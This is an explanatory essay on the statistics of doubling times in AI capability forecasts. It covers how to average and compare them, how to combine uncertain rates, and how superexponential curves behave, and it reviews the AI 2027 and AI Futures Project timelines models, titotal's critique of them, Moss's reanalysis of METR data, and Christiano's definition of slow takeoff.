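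Measuring the same work differently can greatly change the doubling time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models could plan machine-learning experiments. One measure was how much less computing time a model needed than a human expert to reach a given score. By this measure, the best models' advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The other measure was the model's final score relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. If the latest rates continued for another year, the first measure would be 16 times as high and the second 1.8 times, though both come from the same models attempting the same eight tasks.

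## Averaging and comparing doubling times

A forecaster with several estimates of one trend, such as METR's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, may want to average them or say how much faster one is than another. Both are easy to get wrong because the midpoint between two doubling times does not correspond to the midpoint between the two growth rates.

### Three averages of the same two doubling times

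Suppose a quantity has a constant doubling time that is equally likely to be 3 months or 12 months. The best way to average the two depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

| Question | Fast case | Slow case | Average | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long will ten doublings take? | 30 months | 120 months | 75 months | 7.5 months |
| How many doublings will a year bring? | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
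| How much will the quantity grow in a year? | 16× | 2× | 9× | 3.8 months |

The ordinary mean of the two doubling times, 7.5 months, gives the correct expected wait. The expected number of doublings in a year comes from averaging the rates, and 2.5 doublings a year is one every 4.8 months. This figure is the harmonic mean of 3 and 12, which means inverting the numbers, averaging the inverses and inverting the result:

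2 / (1/3 + 1/12) = 4.8

The expected size after a year is 9 times the starting size, which corresponds to a constant doubling time of 3.8 months.

The answers differ because of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. If the graph of a function f bends upward, as a bowl does, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the expected value. The doubling time in months is 12/r, where r is the number of doublings per year, and the graph of 12/r bends upward. It has a height of 12 at a rate of 1 and a height of 3 at a rate of 4. The straight line between those two points is 7.5 high in the middle, but the curve sags below the line and is only 4.8 high there. Growth over a year, 2^r, also bends upward, so the average of 16 and 2 is more than 2^2.5, or 5.7. Uncertainty about the rate therefore lengthens the expected wait and raises the expected size, although the first sounds like slower growth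 and the second like faster growth.

No single doubling time gives the right expected size at every date. The equivalent doubling time is 4.7 months over one month, 3.8 over a year and 3.2 over five years, and it keeps falling toward 3. After five years, the quantity has grown about a million-fold in the fast case and 32-fold in the slow one, so the average, about half a million-fold, comes almost entirely from the fast case.

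Averaging probabilities avoids the problem. The chance of ten doublings within 60 months is 50%, because the fast case takes 30 months and the slow case takes 120. Averaging the doubling times first would put the tenth doubling at 75 months, after the 60-month deadline, while averaging the rates would put it at 48 months, before the deadline.

The choice of average matters less when the estimates are close together. If one doubling time is k times the other, the ordinary mean is (1 + k)²/(4k) times the harmonic mean. The ordinary mean is therefore 56% larger when k is 4, as in the example, and 12.5% larger when k is 2. For doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, it is less than half a percent larger.

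### Growth that alternates between two paces

The choice between averaging growth rates and averaging doubling times also comes up when the doubling times are known exactly but growth switches between a fast pace and a slow one. If a quantity doubles every 3 months for a year and every 12 months for the next year, it doubles five times in 24 months, or once every 4.8 months. Averaging the rates gives this answer because the two paces last equally long. If the quantity instead doubles four times at each pace, the fast doublings take 12 months and the slow ones 48. That is eight doublings in 60 months, or one every 7.5 months, which is the ordinary mean of the doubling times. In both cases, the average doubling time is the total time divided by the total number of doublings.

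Epidemiologists sometimes average over doublings. *Assessing Early Heterogeneity in Doubling Times of the COVID-19 Epidemic across Prefectures*, a study of mainland China in January and February 2020, took the arithmetic mean of each prefecture's successive doubling times. This works for a single place because the times add up to the period they cover. Wuhan's case count doubled 15 times, so its mean doubling time is the total time those doublings took, divided by 15.

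Averaging doubling times across places over the same period requires converting them to rates first. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* estimated doubling times of 1.4 days for Hunan and 3.1 days for Xinjiang. At those rates, cases double 5 times a week in Hunan and 2.3 times a week in Xinjiang. The average is 3.6 doublings a week, or one every 1.9 days, while the mean of the two doubling times is 2.25 days.

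AI forecasts usually divide the future into years, so forecasters should also average growth rates rather than doubling times. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.5 months for a year and then every 7 months for another year. They double 5.1 times in all, or once every 4.7 months on average. A forecaster who used the mean doubling time of 5.25 months would get 4.6 doublings and a final time horizon about a third too short.

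### How much faster?

A percentage fall in doubling time also understates the rise in growth rate. METR's January 2026 revision cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131, which METR described as progress being "20% more rapid". The doubling time fell by about 21%, but the growth rate rose by 26%, because 165/131 is 1.26. If a doubling time falls by a fraction f, the growth rate rises by f/(1 − f). The gap is small for small changes but widens quickly. A 10% fall in the doubling time means 11% faster growth, a 50% fall means 100%, and a 90% fall means 900%.

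The table adds METR's two estimates for models since 2024 and the often-quoted change from 7 months to 3.5.

| Doubling time | Fall in doubling time | Rise in growth rate | Yearly multiple | Rise in yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165.3 to 130.8 days | 21% | 26% | 4.6× to 6.9× | 50% |
| 108.9 to 88.6 days | 19% | 23% | 10.2× to 17.4× | 70% |
| 7 to 3.5 months | 50% | 100% | 3.3× to 10.8× | 228% |

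The revision raised the growth rate by a smaller percentage for models since 2024 than for models since 2023, but it raised the yearly multiple by a larger percentage. This is because the ratio of two yearly multiples depends on the difference between their growth rates, measured in doublings a year. The revision added 0.77 doublings a year to the already fast trend since 2024 and 0.58 to the trend since 2023.

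Halving a doubling time squares the yearly multiple, so the change from 7 months to 3.5 can look much larger than a doubling of the pace. Some commentary on METR's January update put the new pace at about 10× a year, up from about 3×. It also noted that the pace had only doubled on a logarithmic scale, but a reader could easily conclude from the multiples that progress had more than tripled. Multiples are the right figures for comparing where two trends end up, since two years at the faster pace leave time horizons about 11 times as long as two years at the slower one. For comparing speeds, the ratio of the growth rates is better because it stays at 2 whatever the period.

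A ratio of rates also works for measures that have no doubling time, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR drew on that index, thezvi reports, when it found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate of 2 is almost exactly the geometric mean of 1.3 and 3 (the square root of their product). Equivalently, the same progress takes between 33% and 77% as long as before, and the geometric mean of those figures is about half. Expressed as percentage changes, the finding becomes "30% to 200% faster" or "23% to 67% less time", which look like different results.

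Dividing a speed-up among its causes again requires a choice of scale. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If the whole speed-up is exactly 2×, taking 80% of the added pace gives 1.8×, while taking 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74×. For a tenfold speed-up, the two methods would give 8.2× and 6.3×.

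### Adding uncertain rates

Growth rates add when quantities multiply, and their errors combine by a simple rule if they are independent. Suppose training compute grows at 0.4 ± 0.1 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency at 0.5 ± 0.2, where ± marks one standard error. Effective compute then grows at 0.9 OOM a year. The squares of the errors add, so the combined error is

√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

Statisticians call this adding in quadrature. It gives less than the plain sum of 0.3 because an overestimate of one rate will sometimes offset an underestimate of the other. Most of the combined error comes from the larger of the two errors, so knowing the growth of compute exactly would only lower it from 0.22 to 0.20.

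Inverting the result gives a doubling time of 4.0 months, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 7.8 months. Many forecasters start instead from the ranges of the separate doubling times, which are 6.1 to 17.7 months for compute and 4.1 to 33.4 months for algorithms. Applying the reciprocal rule to the two fast ends and then to the two slow ends gives 2.4 to 11.6 months, which is far too wide on the slow side. Each doubling time has a 2.5% chance of being longer than the slow end of its range, so if the errors are independent, the chance that both are is only about 1 in 1,600.

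Adding the doubling times' errors in quadrature is even worse. The slow end of the range for algorithms is 26 months above the central estimate, so this method would give a combined doubling time of 4 months an error of more than 26 months.

When doubling times are published as ranges, a better method is to convert both ends to rates and treat half the difference between them as the error. The forecaster can then add the rates, add the errors in quadrature, and only then convert the result back to a doubling time. If a range is still lopsided after conversion to rates, a simulation is safer.

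Errors are often correlated, and then the formula needs another term:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² + 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, from −1 (they always offset each other) to 1 (they always move together). The central estimate is 4.0 months in every row of the table.

| Correlation | Error in combined rate (OOMs per year) | 95% range of doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 3.3–5.1 months |
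| −0.5 | 0.17 | 2.9–6.4 months |
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.7–7.8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.5–9.5 months |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.4–11.6 months |

Combining the ends of the ranges gives the correct answer only in the last row, where both rates are always slow together or fast together. An investment boom that pays for both chips and researchers could push a forecast's errors in the two rates in the same direction. Negative correlation is common when researchers split a measured total into parts. If they know the growth of effective compute well but not how much of it came from algorithms, overestimating the contribution of algorithms means underestimating the contribution of compute. Treating the two errors as independent would then exaggerate the uncertainty in the total.

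For the difference between two rates, the last term in the formula changes sign, so a positive correlation between their errors makes a change easier to detect. METR's old and new task suites share most of their tasks, so their errors are probably correlated. The revision raised the growth rate since 2023 by 0.58 doublings a year, and the published intervals imply a standard error of almost 0.3 for each estimate. If the errors were independent, the change would be 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure, since METR does not publish one), the change would be 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

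Waiting times add directly when one stage must finish before the next begins. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, added them this way to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers at an AI company while being much faster and cheaper. They listed the gaps between doing well on a benchmark of AI research tasks and reaching that level, estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress, and added up the months in a simulation. They made the times for the gaps positively correlated, reasoning that if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too. This correlation leaves the expected total unchanged but makes very short and very long totals more likely.

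Unlike means, medians do not generally add. Lifland's median for one gap, learning to work without outside feedback, was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. The simulation used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. With this range, the mean is about 21 months. Adding up the medians for all the gaps would therefore greatly understate the expected total.

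### Setting a prior on the time or on the rate

A forecast simulation draws each uncertain input at random, thousands of times, from a prior, a distribution that represents the forecaster's beliefs. A prior that makes every value in a range equally likely is not neutral, because the results depend on whether the range is expressed in doubling times or in doublings per year. If all doubling times from 3 to 12 months are equally likely, the median is 7.5 months, with an 11% chance of a doubling time under 4 months and a 33% chance of one over 9 months. If all rates from 1 to 4 doublings a year are equally likely, the range is the same, but the median doubling time is 4.8 months and the two chances are 33% and 11%. The expected wait for ten doublings is 75 months with the first prior and 55 with the second.

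A log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm, gives the same result in either unit. Its median is 6 months, and both chances are 21%. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used log-uniform priors in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The median would have been 17 if they had spread the probability evenly over the speed-up itself, and 3.8 if they had spread it evenly over the time needed for a given amount of progress.

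A lognormal prior also stays lognormal when inverted. Lifland and Jurkovic used one for the doubling time of METR's time horizon as of March 2025, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They chose its median, about 4.5 months, by weighing doubling times of 7 months for the long-run trend, 3.5 for the trend since 2024 and 2.5 for a separate coding benchmark. Equal weights would have given 4.3 months with the ordinary mean and 3.6 with the harmonic mean, so they gave more weight to the slower long-run trend, which they considered more robust.

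The table compares a lognormal prior with two bell curves that have the same 80% range.

| Prior | Median | Chance of under 2 months | Chance of over 12 months, or no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve over doubling times | 5.8 months | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Lognormal | 4.7 months | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Bell curve over rates | 3.9 months | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The lognormal median is 4.7 months rather than 4.5 because it is the geometric mean of 2.5 and 9. The bell curve over rates has the shortest median doubling time but also the thickest tail at the slow end, with a 2.9% chance of a doubling time over two years or no growth at all. That is about 50 times the chance under the lognormal. The bell curve over doubling times has a problem at the fast end, where 1.2% of its draws are negative and a simulation has to discard them or replace them with some minimum.

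These tails matter most for dates far from the median. When the range of doubling times is narrow, the choice of prior has little effect. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* put the doubling time between 3.7 and 5.1 months. A uniform prior over those times gives a median of 4.4 months, compared with 4.3 months for a uniform prior over the corresponding rates.

New data can narrow a prior, making both extremes less likely. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw a reasonable case that the year's results made full automation of AI research by 2033 more likely, because they increased confidence in a fairly fast doubling time. But the results also made atypically fast progress, which had seemed quite plausible before, less likely. He thought this and other reasons for longer forecasts outweighed the case for shorter ones.

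### How the AI Futures Project revised its doubling time

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses the current doubling time of METR's time horizon as an input to its model for predicting when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

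Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's version of the forecast and to 4.5 in Lifland's, partly because METR's new trend was faster and the latest models had strong results. Kokotajlo's doubling time fell by 27%, so his growth rate rose by 38%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0. Lifland's fell by 18%, and his rate rose by 22%. The same cut in months raises the growth rate more when the doubling time is already shorter. Another cut of 1.5 months, from 4 to 2.5, would add 1.8 doublings a year to Kokotajlo's rate, more than twice as much as the first.

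Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, but the doubling time was only one cause. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with his own 4.5 moved Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. The 26 months from April 2026 to June 2028 hold 6.5 doublings at 4 months each, so adding half a month to each gives almost the same delay, 3.25 months. Lifland thought they disagreed because he gave a little more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend.

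In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of predicting the date. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and Kokotajlo set its input as a doubling time of 5 months for the speed-up beyond 1×. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, with median growth of 5–7× a year. That is a doubling every 4.3 to 5.2 months, so the two inputs are much closer than they look. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10× a year, and the forecasters expected it to slow. A drop from 10× to 5–7× reduces the number of doublings per year by only 15–30%, even though the annual multiplier falls by up to half.

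The forecasters ran each of the three methods separately and combined the resulting forecasts in a weighted mixture, rather than averaging the methods' doubling times. A mixture averages probabilities, so it gives the same answer whichever unit each input uses.

A mixture still depends on the tails of the forecasts in it, and those tails can be very uneven. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 90% date is more than 50 years after the median, while the 10% date is only five years before it. Inverting rates to get times stretches the slow side of any such forecast, but Lifland had also moved his dates later to allow for model errors and shortages of training data.

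Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's report. They checked both the model's inputs and its structure to find out why it had given such a low probability, but reached no firm conclusion. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

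## Doubling times that change over time

Doubling times are better suited than growth rates to estimating when a quantity will reach a given level. A forecaster can count the doublings needed and add up the time each should take, even if those times differ. For example, if three doublings take 7, 5 and 4 months, the quantity grows eightfold in 16 months. The hard parts are choosing which quantity to count and judging whether later doublings will take as long as earlier ones.

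### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use this method to predict when an automated coder will arrive. They extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2×, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20×. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19:

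log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that the forecasters discussed.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder at 32× | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
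| Current uplift of 4× | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04× | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target matters little, because raising it from 20× to 32× adds less than one doubling. The current uplift matters much more. The 4× comes from an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026. The 1.04× is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The two values differ by less than a factor of four, but uplift minus 1 is 75 times as large at 4× as at 1.04×, a difference of more than six doublings, or 31 months.

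Subtracting 1 from uplift makes sense because programmers without AI have an uplift of 1, so the remainder is the AI's contribution, but it also shortens the doubling time. According to the AI Futures Project, surveys of Anthropic employees showed uplift rising from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. Uplift grew 3.2-fold, doubling every 4.2 months. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every 1.95 months. If the first trend continued, uplift would rise from 4× to 20× in 9.7 months, compared with 5.2 months for the second. The two measures grow at nearly the same rate once uplift is large, so the choice between them matters most in the early years, when forecasters have to fit the trend.

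The surveys are also hard to compare. The 1.25× was the median answer from employees chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4× was a geometric mean. The model behind the 4× figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was also well ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. The forecasters corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have reached the same capability. That spreads the 3.6 doublings over about 12.5 months and lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

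Durations are also easy to adjust when progress is faster or slower than expected. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, had an automated coder arriving about 21 months later. In August 2026, the group judged that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 28, which gives mid-2027, and at 60% they become 35, which gives early 2028.

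In the group's full model, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 is nearly constant while AI is far from automating all coding, then shortens as the last tasks that need people disappear. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research and for changes in how fast compute and staff grow. Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's estimate.

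### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple version shortens every doubling by the same percentage. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, n doublings take

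T₀ · (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

With these numbers, ten doublings take 26 months, instead of the 40 they would take if the doubling time stayed at 4 months. As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the total time approaches T₀/α, which is also 40 months. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before that limit: the first takes 4 of the 40 months, and the second takes 3.6 of the remaining 36. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within 40 months, and the quantity grows without bound as the limit approaches.

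| Reduction per doubling | Four doublings | Ten doublings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 months | 40.0 months | None |
| 5% | 14.8 months | 32.1 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 13.8 months | 26.1 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 11.8 months | 17.9 months | 20 months |

Halving the reduction from 10% to 5% doubles the limit from 40 months to 80, but the first four doublings take only a month longer, so a short record is little help in estimating the limit. Dividing by an uncertain number, α, causes trouble here too. If the data are consistent with any reduction from 0% to 10%, the limit could be 40 months away, centuries away or nonexistent.

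### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 scenario came with a timelines model by Lifland and Jurkovic in which doubling times could shrink. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder". The time horizon started at 15 minutes, and its first doubling took 4.5 months in the median case. The forecasters gave roughly equal probabilities to exponential growth and to superexponential growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They then adjusted both for AI speeding up AI research.

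In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the verbal description of the superexponential case into an equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. With the model's median inputs, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the start of 2029. For 2030 the equation gives a complex number, because the bracket is negative and the exponent is not a whole number.

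The limit makes the required time horizon matter much less. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Assuming 167 working hours a month, these are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Without any speed-up from AI research, the two growth assumptions give:

| Horizon needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
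|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ 80-fold. That disagreement is worth 28 months under exponential growth but less than 8 under superexponential growth.

The limit T₀/α does not depend on the starting horizon either. titotal pointed out that a horizon of one nanosecond would still become infinite in 45 months. A Reddit user tested this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median forecast moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

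Near the end of 2025, Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the objection if forecasters apply it consistently. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. If each of those earlier doublings took longer than the next by the same rule, the first would take 16 years and the limit would be more than 160 years away. But the original model treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs, so changing one did not change the other.

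The forecasters gave two main reasons for expecting superexponential growth. First, task length is measured in human time, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. It could reach that horizon with finite compute only if growth eventually became superexponential. Second, planning and correcting mistakes are useful in all long projects, so extending the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require fewer new skills than extending it from one minute to two.

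According to titotal, neither reason justified this particular curve. AI systems learn from examples, and short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than year-long projects, so long tasks could be especially hard for AI. The curve also behaves oddly near its limit. With the model's median inputs, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too little time for compute, data or staff to change much. The argument from infinite horizons is stronger, but it implies only that growth must speed up at some point, not that the speed-up has begun or that it is 10% per doubling.

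To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves were almost identical over the period with data, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The critique also included six curves that could each be said to fit the data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some points, but titotal endorsed none of them.

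| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually, with no limit date | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
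| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The forecasters said they agreed with this part of the critique. They also agreed that the apparent speed-up in METR's recent data was weak evidence for superexponential growth, and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments. They concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%.

Their most important correction concerned how fast AI would speed up research, and it involved the same choice of quantity as the uplift model. In Lifland's median case, the speed-up rose from 1.1× at the start to 8.5× at the superhuman coder. The code interpolated between these numbers on a logarithmic scale, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06×, at the halfway point. Running the code's formula backward, titotal found a speed-up of about 0.6× in 2022, which would mean AI tools had slowed research down. Lifland had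 meant to interpolate the speed-up minus 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, at the halfway point, and so a speed-up of 1.87×. Fixing this error alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

The forecasters also found a mistake in a widely shared graph, which was not model output. The caption said that each doubling of the horizon got 15% easier, but the code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, and doubling a number's logarithm squares the number.

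The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems the two had raised, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They argued that 2027 was still a serious possibility and that a flawed model was better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but the median moved 27 months without any new data on AI, which shows how much the original date had depended on modelling choices.

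### Counting doublings in effective compute

In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier one at the end of 2025, each doubling of the time horizon takes a certain amount of effective compute rather than time. If the next doubling needs τ orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the one after needs d·τ, the third d²·τ, and so on. The horizon grows exponentially in the logarithm of effective compute if d is 1, superexponentially if d is below 1, and subexponentially if d is above 1. When d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after τ/(1 − d) OOMs, which is 12.5τ for Lifland's median d of 0.92.

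The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose the next doubling needs 0.4 OOMs and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, so the doubling takes 4 months. If d is 0.92, the limit is 5 OOMs away, which at that rate takes 50 months. It would take 100 months if growth slowed to 0.6 OOMs a year, or 25 months if AI research raised it to 2.4. A model that defines the shortening of doublings in calendar time needs a separate adjustment for such changes, like the one in the AI 2027 model for research speed-ups.

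The value of d is still largely a guess. Lifland checked it by estimating how hard successive doublings should be at different task lengths, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. He expected substantial acceleration only for tasks lasting weeks or months, so a constant d seemed to make growth accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted his estimates better.

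The AI Futures Project takes a similar approach to revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, or doubled for every 4.5 points. When the index rises 15 points a year, revenue doubles every 3.6 months. If the index rose twice as fast, revenue would double in half the time, even though the relationship between revenue and capabilities would be unchanged. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute companies devote to serving customers.

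By August 2026, the group preferred coding uplift to time horizon, partly because d was uncertain. It is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much growth will accelerate on the way there. The required uplift is easier to estimate, and the forecast depends less on acceleration.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher (AI that can replace the best human AI researchers) to 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. At the same time, the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

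The forecasters' methods gave different dates depending on how each treated acceleration. Extending self-reported labor uplift at a constant doubling time gave mid-2028. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. The full model, in which automation keeps speeding up progress, gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when the forecasters kept only simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7× in November 2026. Requiring simulations to match a 1.2× speed-up in May as well made the forecast later, because it ruled out many of the steepest paths.

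Not everyone accepted the new dates. In thezvi's view, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was below 50%, though not far below. Naam reported that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short window for estimating a growth rate, but Naam's comparison uses real research work, which METR's tasks only approximate.

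### Different curves that fit the same data

Moss's Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four shapes for the growth of AI ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months. A quadratic curve makes that growth superexponential, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, judged by how well they predicted results left out of the fit and how closely their predicted success rates matched the real ones.

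The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average predicted dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
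| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The straight line reaches a one-month time horizon ten months later than the quadratic, and a 125-year horizon 31 months later. The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, which average 4.4 months each on the straight line, close to the current doubling time, and 2.4 months each on the quadratic. The credible intervals don't include uncertainty about which curve shape is right.

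Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like the one in the AI 2027 model. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law estimates were slightly firmer and favored acceleration over slowing growth.

A METR researcher commented that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the more curved shapes probably would not fit those early points. The researcher expected an exponential and a slightly superexponential power law to fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, and the curves still fit about equally well. But the longer record has a kink around 2024 that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The kink could be a one-time switch to a faster exponential or part of a continuing acceleration, and these imply very different doubling times for the next few years.

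METR staff also disputed Moss's claim that their 80% time horizons apply to tasks of typical difficulty for their length. They said METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard together, so its figures are closer to those for a task picked at random. Moss agreed that the description was wrong.

### A definition of slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used changing doubling times to define a "slow takeoff" for advanced AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year. World output now grows about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes more than two decades to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extraordinary by historical standards.

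Sevilla called this a terrible definition, in large part because doubling times are unintuitive. Christiano answered that he would probably defend it. Sevilla is right that few readers would recognize a four-year doubling as 19% annual growth. But his objections about calculation and noise are weak here, because the definition does not combine doubling times, and checking it only requires comparing world output at the start and end of an interval, without fitting a trend.

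Doubling times also suit Christiano's question of how abruptly growth speeds up. Suppose output accelerates smoothly, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took. A four-year doubling is then followed by one that takes 4r years. If r is at least 1/4, that is a year or more, so the four-year doubling is complete before any one-year doubling begins, and takeoff counts as slow. If r is less than 1/4, the two intervals overlap and takeoff counts as fast.

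The word "slow" can still mislead, because a takeoff that counts as slow could leave people very little time to adapt after the four-year doubling. If r is 0.3, the next doubling takes 1.2 years and the one after that takes a little over 4 months. If nothing stopped the acceleration, all the doublings after the four-year one would fit into about 1.7 years.

A more serious weakness is that the definition depends only on output at the start and end of each interval. If output grew 3% a year for three years and then 83% in the fourth, it would double over four years without doubling in any one of them. This would count as a slow takeoff despite the sudden jump. Requiring growth of at least 19% in each of the four years would exclude this case. The definition could also make takeoff look too fast. If a disaster halved world output and output recovered within a year, the recovery would count as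 a one-year doubling.

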